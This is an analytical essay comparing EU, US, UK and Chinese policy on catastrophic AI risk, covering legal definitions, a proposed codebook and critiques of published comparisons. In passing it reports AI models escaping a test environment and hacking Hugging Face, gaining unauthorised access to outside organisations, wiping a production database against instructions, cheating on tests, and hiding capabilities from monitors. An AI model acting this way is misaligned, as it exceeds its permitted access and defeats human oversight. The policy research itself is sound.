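# Comparing attention to catastrophic AI risk in EU, US, UK and Chinese policy

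## What is being compared, and why it is hard

The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China have all issued official texts that deal with catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control. It is hard to show whether the four give comparable attention to that risk, because the texts range from a regulation with heavy fines to a premier's warning, and they were written mostly for domestic purposes and in different languages.

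Funders who look for neglected problems want this comparison because a grant for testing dangerous models may achieve less where a public body already tests them. Diplomats want it to find common ground. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the dialogue's launch, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). People who run such a channel need to know which incidents both sides already regard as dangerous. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents to inform such talks.

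Legislators tend to encounter the comparison as a claim that another jurisdiction is ahead or behind. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, placed the EU a distant third in the AI race, while the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said that the EU's rules put Europe "in the position to shape global efforts". *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a chapter on the UK's international leadership. Leading in building AI is different from leading in writing rules for it, and neither is the same as paying attention to catastrophic risk.

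### Four meanings of attention

Attention here means what a government devotes to a risk in its texts and institutions. It takes four forms, and a government can have one without the others.

*Mention*, the weakest form of attention, means that an official text or speaker names the risk. China's premier, Li Qiang, did so when he warned that the world risks "losing control" of frontier technologies such as AI, as reported in eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), a survey by the news agency AFP. *Duty* means that a rule requires someone to act on the risk. According to the European Commission, companies that provide the most advanced models in the EU have had to assess and mitigate those models' systemic risks since 2 August 2025. *Enforcement* means that an authority uses its powers over those who have the duty. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on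 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Resources* means money and staff. DSIT (2025), then Britain's technology ministry, planned £60 million a year for the country's AI Security Institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

The EU's duty was in force for a year before the EU had power to enforce it. A comparison that scored enforcement would therefore have given the EU nothing in July 2026 and something in September, although the duty itself had not changed. The United Kingdom, by contrast, funds an institute to study advanced models, but no statute lets that institute demand access to them.

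Some acts do not fit neatly into one of the four categories. In October 2026 the European Commission convened a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, on incidents in which people lost control of models. The meeting put the subject on record and took up experts' time, so it counts as mention and arguably as resources, but it did not require companies to do anything.

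Resources are also hard to compare, because the convenient figure for Britain is a budget and for the EU a headcount. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. McNeil reported 38 more posts at the end of July 2026. Both budgets and headcounts also have to be judged against the amount of work to be done, since an office can be larger than its foreign counterparts and still too small to enforce its own law. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

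### How the four make AI policy

The EU's central text is the AI Act of 2024, a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Companies may show compliance in another way, but most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can demand information or access to a model, require the provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, or ask the provider to withdraw the model.

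The United States had no federal AI statute when eNCA carried AFP's survey in October 2026. Federal policy came from the president, through voluntary pledges by companies and through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety testing. Siddiqui and colleagues had already finished an analysis that relied heavily on that order, and had to add a note about the revocation. Members of Congress draft bills, and states pass binding laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. "The United States" can therefore mean the federal government alone or the federal government and the states together. Siddiqui and colleagues included only national documents, so their analysis left out California's laws.

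British policy on the most advanced models runs largely through the AI Security Institute, which studies what those models can do and develops ways to reduce their risks. The institute has no statute of its own, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) described it as a directorate of DSIT, a government ministry. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps. New policy often arrives as an announcement, such as the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) said the institute was treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The government may yet gain statutory powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*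 (Smith, 2026) reported that in October ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems.

In China the Communist Party sets the direction. For example, a resolution of its 20th Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". State agencies write regulations that bind companies, such as the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2026 rules on companion chatbots. Standards and technical frameworks rank below these, and many come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. One TC260 standard specifies what developers should disclose about their models, while the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework is guidance. Speeches by top leaders also matter, because the officials who draft the other documents read them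 as signals.

### Coding: how researchers turn texts into data

Researchers usually compare material like this by coding it. They assign documents or passages to categories using a codebook, which is a set of written rules, and then count the results. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a good example, the codebook for Georgetown University's archive of AI laws, standards and governance documents. It contains 77 codes. Most have a detailed definition, and the more complex ones also have a sample of text that would justify the code and a list of keywords that may signal it. One annotator reads a law in full and decides whether each code applies anywhere in it. A second annotator then reviews all of this work and discusses any disagreements with the first.

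AGORA's code for harm to physical health or safety covers "death, injury, or a reduction in lifespan", and its sample text is a testing rule for a medical device that detects gastrointestinal lesions. The code suits a general archive, but by itself it is nearly useless for studying catastrophic risk. It has no threshold of scale, which a codebook for catastrophic risk needs, so a rule on faulty medical devices would get the same tag as a rule on engineered pandemics.

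A codebook also determines which parts of a document count. Arnold and colleagues tell annotators to consider only the operative text of a law and to ignore material such as the "findings of Congress" at the head of an American bill. If a bill opened with three pages on human extinction and then set up a scholarship programme, annotators would ignore the three pages. The rule is defensible, but it makes AGORA's tags closer to a measure of what laws require than of what they mention, so it would be a mistake to use them to study how often governments talk about catastrophe.

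Comparisons also depend on the unit of analysis, the piece of text that is coded as one item, which can be a whole document, a section or a single passage. At its launch, AGORA coded whole instruments, though its staff split up sprawling ones such as the annual American defence authorisation act. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted AGORA's categories and applied them to individual passages. Their sample held about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones but fairly even numbers of coded passages. A count of documents would therefore suggest that China had far more to say on the subject than the US, a difference that mostly disappears in a count of passages. Neither count is good evidence about the two governments, because the researchers chose the sample themselves and included company papers.

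Language models now do some of this reading. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, published in April 2026 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that researchers used one to map over 1,000 AGORA documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which displays the results, warns that the model tended to overstate how much the documents covered. It also warns that the collection is mostly American and in English, so its patterns should not be taken as global.

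### Unlike concepts, languages and legal instruments

Even with better codebooks and more patient coders, three obstacles would remain. The most basic is that the jurisdictions use different concepts. The Commission's list of systemic risks, as quoted by McNeil, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Some of these could kill a great many people, but others, especially threats to fundamental rights, can be grave without being catastrophic in the sense used here. Counting EU passages on systemic risk would therefore overstate the EU's attention to catastrophe.

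Shared phrases can mislead just as badly. When the EU's Scientific Panel met to discuss loss of control, it meant incidents with particular models. Li Qiang used "losing control" to mean what may happen to a whole technology if governments regulate it too slowly. The two ideas are related, but a coder who gave them the same tag would wrongly record that the speakers agreed.

Differences in wording also make the comparison harder. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose between meanings that the original leaves open. According to eNCA, Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. A keyword search for superintelligence in American documents would show a surge from that date that reflected no new concern. Berkowitz (2026) notes in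 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Xinhua described the two countries' talks as a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua also described a channel for AI-related incidents, which the headline of ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called a "safety channel". Someone coding from headlines would record a reference to safety that the Chinese wording does not support.

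The legal instruments differ most visibly. On the same day as that order, the heads of the major AI companies signed a White House accord that promised independent audits and board-level oversight of their most advanced models. The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". A European provider that neglects its duties under the AI Act risks a fine. A simple count of texts on the oversight of powerful models would give the two equal weight.

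Published claims of agreement often rest on counts of this kind, whether or not the count is stated. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Its evidence for a shared belief in testing before release includes a voluntary American scheme, a framework from a Shanghai laboratory, another from a company in the United Arab Emirates, and the AI Act. The commentary concedes that vocabulary differs and that the legal instruments are often incompatible. The major powers may share these worries, but the evidence does not show that their governments are doing comparable things about them,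 since two of the four examples are not government texts and only one creates a legal duty.

Even when a law is binding, it can be unclear what it covers. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. But the AI Act has an exemption for research, and lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say that the exemption covers testing. A researcher who codes the Act as covering loss of control during testing is therefore taking a side in a legal dispute.

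## Fixing a definition of catastrophic risk that fits all four

Comparing the four jurisdictions requires a single definition of catastrophic risk that can be applied to both a European regulation and a Chinese framework. No existing official definition works for all four. American legislators have defined the risk in law by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage. The EU has a legal term without numbers, and neither Britain nor China appears to have a legal definition of catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

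### What the legal texts include and leave out

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on a model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. A model that helped someone make a pathogen could meet it, and so perhaps could one that carried the same discrimination into thousands of hiring tools. Elsewhere, the Act counts an incident that causes a single death as a "serious incident", but that is far too low a threshold for a catastrophe.

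California's SB 53 is much more specific. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

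- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that was already public in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Less obviously, it also seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a gang directed a model step by step, however many people died, because it covers cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human oversight.

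New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definition, although older summaries give another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the December 2025 version, in which "critical harm" began at 100 deaths. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 aligned key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), uses the term "catastrophic risk". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the text, gives the threshold as "more than fifty people" or more than $1 billion. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a bill with wording very close to SB 53's but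 a threshold of 100 people. Legislators changed the number while drafting, so 50 is a convention. A third state, Illinois, has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Two bills in Congress take different approaches. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons that a model might help with, which would close the gap for human-directed cyberattacks. It also specifies that a fall in a company's share value is not property damage.

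The other, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists four kinds of "covered incident". Only one depends on an amount of harm: conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three, which don't require anyone to be hurt, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, the system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

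The Kill Switch bill does not define "catastrophic", although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as a measure for systems that can cause "catastrophic harm". A coder working from the press release would score the bill differently from one working from its text. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not cover the incident most closely associated with it.

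British and Chinese texts do set casualty figures, but for emergencies in general rather than for AI. In Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious threats, the top grade for deaths starts above 1,000. China's 2007 regulation on reporting industrial accidents puts an accident in the most serious class if it causes at least 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan in direct losses. China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by where they arise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the framework's two classes as risks inherent in the technology (models, data and systems) and risks in its applications (cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics). Almost any of these categories could include both catastrophic and minor harms.

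| Text | Legal term | People | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | In force |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
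| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Bill; sponsors are revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incident | At least 10 killed (one trigger of four) | At least $100 million in economic damage (same trigger) | Bill in committee |
| UK AI policy | None | No figure | No figure | |
| Chinese AI policy | None | No figure | No figure | |

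### A codebook

A workable codebook takes each passage through three steps.

1. *Severity.* A passage meets the test if it describes harm to which AI materially contributes and which, in one event or one connected chain of events, would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. It also meets the test if it describes a loss of control over advanced AI that people have no clear way to reverse. The passage need not contain a number. Words such as "mass casualties" or "threat to human survival" are enough, and so is an event that plainly exceeds the threshold, such as an engineered pandemic.
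2. *Pathway.* The coder tags the passage as CBRN misuse, cyber offence, loss of control or other, with more than one tag where needed. Attacks that humans direct count as cyber offence, whatever SB 53 leaves out.
3. *Explicitness.* A passage that meets the severity test scores 2 (explicit). It scores 1 (implied) if it names one of the first three pathways without indicating how bad the harm would be, or if it refers to large-scale harm to life or safety from advanced AI without describing an event. Everything else scores 0 (no mention), including passages that carry only the tag "other" and fail the severity test.

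SB 53's definition scores 2 on all three named pathways. Article 3(65) scores 1 because it refers to large-scale harm to health and safety but describes no event. The scores measure only mentions, so a coder should include preambles and legislative findings, which AGORA's annotators ignore. For example, one of SB 53's findings names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as catastrophic risks, which counts as a mention even though it imposes no obligations.

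The threshold of 50 people is low for the word "catastrophic". Chin reserves the term for harm such as several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. But at that level SB 53's definition would be coded as implied rather than explicit, even though SB 53 is a law on catastrophic risk, and the codebook would be of little use for comparing laws. The Kill Switch bill's threshold of 10 deaths is too low, because a single bus crash can kill that many. A threshold of 50 also matches the enacted American definitions. Researchers should still recode a sample at 1,000 deaths, where the British register's top grade starts, to check whether the ranking of the four jurisdictions depends on the threshold.

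The sum of money has some support from outside AI policy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched for an existing American standard and found one in a 2011 national risk assessment led by the Department of Homeland Security. In that assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. For floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, the threshold was $100 million, the same as in the Kill Switch bill.

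SB 53 requires a single incident, and the codebook loosens this to a connected chain of events. An attack on a hospital network may kill people over several weeks, and it would be odd to exclude those deaths. Without the limit to connected events, ordinary harms would qualify when added together, since enough separate frauds will eventually cost a billion dollars. The limit does not apply to lasting loss of control, which could happen gradually and without any incident that an official could date.

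### Three sizes of "loss of control"

Of the three named pathways, loss of control is the hardest for coders to classify, because official definitions range from a model that ignores an instruction to one that nobody can ever stop. The EU's code of practice, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large international group of experts, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to Stix and colleagues, the European wording arguably covers things that already happen, such as a model cheating on a test or a coding agent wiping a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither example would meet the report's definition, because people easily regained control.

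American bills tend to define loss of control broadly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The Kill Switch bill has a similar but shorter list, under the general heading of a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined and narrows it by its consequences. A model's evasion of control is a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 people or $1 billion are at stake, whereas a "critical safety incident" requires only one death or bodily injury from loss of control. The FRONTIER Act drops even that requirement from its definition of an incident.

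*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a still broader definition, in which control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can then lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI has disrupted something they depend on, such as the food supply. The paper acknowledges that, on this view, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. The definition may help to explain how societies gradually lose control of things they care about, but it is unusable for coding because nearly any harm from AI would qualify.

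Stix and colleagues distinguish three grades of loss of control, which can be used to sort these definitions. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the $1.4 billion threshold and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, urges policymakers to state which grade they mean, because each requires different obligations and responses.

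The grades are more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but used the same dollar estimate for both, so the second axis adds no information. The damage ranges from $30 billion to $550 trillion, which puts all 12 scenarios well above the line between Deviation and Bounded. That line comes from the government's risk assessment, and the scenarios don't test whether it is in the right place.

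Even so, the number of texts that cover loss of control depends heavily on the grade required. Of six legal or quasi-legal texts (the EU code, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill), all cover it if Deviation is enough. If the text must tie loss of control to harm above the severity threshold, three remain, all American (SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is arguable under this test, because its list ends with unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity", but the other items need no harm. If the text must require that people have no clear path to regaining control, none of the six qualifies. Depending on the definition, a researcher could therefore correctly report that both the EU and the US define the danger, that only the US does, or that neither does.

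The codebook uses the middle option. A passage scores 2 for loss of control if it describes a Bounded or Strict case. It scores 1 if it mentions loss of control without indicating a grade, as the EU code and Li Qiang's warning about "losing control" of frontier technologies both do. A passage that clearly concerns only Deviation, such as a rule on what to do when a coding agent deletes files, keeps the pathway tag but scores 0. Researchers should publish the broad count beside the main one, since they can calculate it from the existing tags.

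### Rulings on four hard cases

*Harmful manipulation in the EU code.* Harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks that the code specifies, means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions. A passage about it gets the tag "other" and a score of 0 unless it links manipulation to an outcome that meets the severity test, such as deceiving an official into starting a war. The risk's listing is no evidence that the code's drafters expected manipulation to cause mass casualties, even though nuclear weapons are on the same list. Because this rule excludes one of the EU's four listed risks by default, a comparison should state the EU's result with and without the rule.

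*Social stability in Chinese rules.* China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that undermines "social stability". Such passages also score 0, because the harm they describe is usually the spread of forbidden content, such as a post critical of the government, which has little to do with catastrophe. The case against this ruling is stronger than the case against the ruling on manipulation, because Chin's definition of catastrophe includes severe disruption of the social and political order, and Chinese officials may well regard a breakdown of order as the worst thing AI could cause. A passage would meet the test if it described such a breakdown with mass casualties or very large losses, but not if it only used stability as a stock phrase. Coders should keep a list of passages that fall in between, because resolving every doubt against China would by itself produce a low Chinese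 score.

*American export controls.* National security covers military rivalry and industrial advantage as well as catastrophe, so it does not count alone, and the coder has to look for the danger behind it. According to an article by Representative Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after the government concluded that their guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. If that reason appears in the directive, it scores 2 for cyber offence, even though its legal form is a trade measure. The article is evidence only of what Lieu believes the government concluded, so the coder should not score the directive from it alone. Under this ruling, a score will be too low if a government keeps its real reasons secret. Export rules may also cite weapons of mass destruction as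 standard wording, which would give a rule on computer chips a 2 that overstates the government's concern with AI.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a team that works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A passage about these crimes scores 0, however grave they are, because the victims are harmed in many separate events. If the passage also covers chemical weapons or attacks on infrastructure, the coder scores only that part. Spending is much harder to separate, because research on how criminals get round a model's safeguards also shows how terrorists might, and the institute's planned budget is a single sum. Any figure for resources should note that the budget can't be divided between the two.

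### Whether the threshold is American

Critics could object that this exercise imports an American framing. Only American texts on AI attach numbers to catastrophe, and SB 53 will naturally pass a severity test copied from it. The AI Act is designed to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and Chinese rules treat political order as part of security. On this view, using a codebook based on casualties and dollar losses predetermines which government appears to take catastrophic risk most seriously.

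The objection is partly wrong. British emergency planning and Chinese accident law already count casualties, using figures of 1,000 and 30 deaths respectively. The American approach is new only in putting such a count into a law on AI. The codebook also does not require other governments' documents to include one. A Chinese passage about AI-assisted bioweapons that cause mass deaths scores 2 without giving a number.

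The objection does hold against the explicitness scale. A statute with a numerical definition automatically scores 2, while a strategy that expresses the same concern in general terms may score 1. This favours the American states and penalises the EU in particular, since Article 3(65) does not describe events. The best remedy is to report, for each jurisdiction, both the share of passages that score 2 and the share that score at least 1. If the US leads on the first measure but not the second, the difference is probably due to drafting style.

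Any scoring rule reflects a choice about what to measure. This codebook covers only catastrophe in a narrow sense, so it gives a power failure costing $1 billion a 2 and mass surveillance a 0, even though a European legislator may reasonably think the surveillance is worse. A low score is therefore no evidence that a government takes the other harms of AI lightly.

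## Choosing the documents, and what published comparisons found

Two researchers using the same codebook in December 2026 would report different levels of American attention if one included state laws and the other used only national texts. The sample with state laws will contain SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose definitions score 2 on all three named pathways. The national sample will omit both, and many of its strongest passages will come from bills that Congress has not passed.

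Published comparisons differ at least this much in what they include. None of those discussed here set out to measure attention to catastrophic risk in all four jurisdictions, so anyone using their results needs to check first what each one sampled.

### Governments and companies in one sample

Siddiqui and colleagues took their government texts from the Digital Policy Alert database and from a 2023 report on AI safety in China by the organisation Concordia AI. They also included white papers and model release papers from companies. They collected all the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June. Most of the texts dated from 2023 or later, but the team went back to 2021 where material was scarce, especially for Chinese companies, and kept some older Chinese rules that later ones build on.

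Besides subnational rules, the team left out international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions, because it wanted to know what each country tells a domestic audience. The government documents it included were all official texts, except for two widely discussed Chinese draft AI laws, which were written by scholars and had not been adopted by any legislature.

The result was 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. To a large extent, the study compares Chinese companies with the White House and its agencies. Companies wrote 115 of the Chinese passages, almost half, but only 22 of the American ones. The American executive branch wrote 161 of the American passages (85%), whereas Chinese state and party bodies wrote 82 of the Chinese ones (34%).

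The researchers included companies because they sit on standards committees, give evidence to legislators and show how rules work in practice. Those are good reasons when looking for topics for dialogue, but not when studying government attention, because a Tencent report on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) is no evidence that the Chinese government shares the concern.

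Two team members separately graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk and each way of governing AI, then settled their differences by discussion. They graded agreement "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The team published no statistic on how often the graders agreed, so readers cannot tell whether another team would have given the same grades.

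| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
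| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Nearly everything in this table that bears on catastrophe falls under one entry, "dangerous capabilities". The category combines CBRN weapons, cyber offence, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication, and its single grade of "moderate" hides large differences between them. The researchers saw quite strong overlap on CBRN weapons, although the Chinese texts raised the subject less often. They found little recognition of persuasion as a danger in China, and some Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and evasion of human control, but far more discussion of these last three in the United States.

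That last finding matters most for anyone who studies loss of control, but the only source that Siddiqui and colleagues cite for it is Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. They cite the same order for CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They argue that American policy has a good deal of continuity between administrations, citing export controls and standards-setting, but neither of these is a statement of concern about AI escaping human control. The study is therefore good evidence of how the two countries' texts compared in spring 2024, but weak evidence of how they compare now.

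Privacy was the only risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found weak overlap. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, however, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) listed it among the risks that the EU, the United States and China all address, and found overlap even in the details. The choice of documents can explain little of this difference, because both teams used Biden's order and Siddiqui and colleagues cite four of the five Chinese texts that Zeng and colleagues used. A more likely explanation is that Zeng and colleagues mainly recorded whether a government names a risk, while Siddiqui and colleagues judged whether two governments understand it in the same way. Researchers should therefore check whether studies applied the same test before attributing a disagreement to the choice of documents.

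Zeng and colleagues drew their categories from eight government texts and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line by hand and avoided language models, which they feared would invent risks. They arranged the risks in a hierarchy, with four broad headings at the top and 314 specific risks at the bottom. That total is a poor measure of breadth, because 42% of the specific risks concern just two subjects, privacy and discrimination. The team produced 72 by combining ways of violating privacy with types of sensitive data, and another 60 by combining forms of discrimination with characteristics such as age or religion.

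Their company sample consists of acceptable-use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. The team deliberately left out responsible scaling policies and preparedness policies, in which companies tie the release of a model to tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The exclusion fits the team's aim of comparing companies' prohibitions with legal ones. But it removes the company documents that deal most directly with catastrophic risk, so the 314 categories are a poor basis for judging how seriously companies take that risk.

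### Large archives and short lists

The nearest thing to a study of every document, rather than a hand-picked sample, is the map of the AGORA archive by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET. According to CSET, the team ran a pilot in October 2025 that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. The April 2026 update uses a copy of the archive that the MIT AI Risk Initiative took on 23 March.

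Testing the model on six documents gives little reason to trust it with a thousand. All six came from American jurisdictions, so the test could not show how well the model handles a European regulation or a translated Chinese standard. When the updated map appeared, a systematic validation study was still under way, and the team asked readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the risks covered in the most documents are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. Those covered in the fewest are AI welfare, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The high ranking of governance failure is doubtful. The Initiative said on an earlier page that this ranking could not be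 used because the model had misapplied the category, which is meant for descriptions of how oversight might fail. The model tended to credit documents that merely set up some oversight. The current page still lists governance failure second.

The map is biased towards American documents. A follow-up, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), kept only US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. That left 684, which suggests that US federal documents make up about two thirds of the archive, before counting any state law.

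The follow-up is useful as a study of US federal policy because it distinguishes brief mentions of a risk from detailed treatment. A document gets "minimal coverage" if it has a few sentences on a risk, and "good coverage" if it sets out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Federal documents that cover it (of 684) | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
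| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (48.5%) | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (5.6%) | 10 |
| Risks from interacting AI systems | 9 (1.3%) | 1 |

The closest of the 24 categories to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. It appears in as many federal documents as environmental harm, but only ten of them set out measures against it. Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons appears about three times as often, and the documents that raise it are more likely to propose specific measures.

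These rows cannot be added up, because one document can appear in several of them. They also do not correspond to the pathways in the codebook above. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion and political strategy, and the category for cyberattacks has no minimum scale. An appendix to the study also swaps the definitions of weapons misuse and fraud. This is probably an error in the table, since the labels are consistent in the body of the paper, but it is relevant to anyone quoting the figure of 112.

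The 5.6% share may reflect neglect, but it also depends on what the other 646 documents are. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that mentions AI as a possible research priority for fellows at the National Weather Service. It counts as much as a major executive order, a limitation that Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Each minor provision like this lowers the share of documents about catastrophe, even if officials are no less concerned about it.

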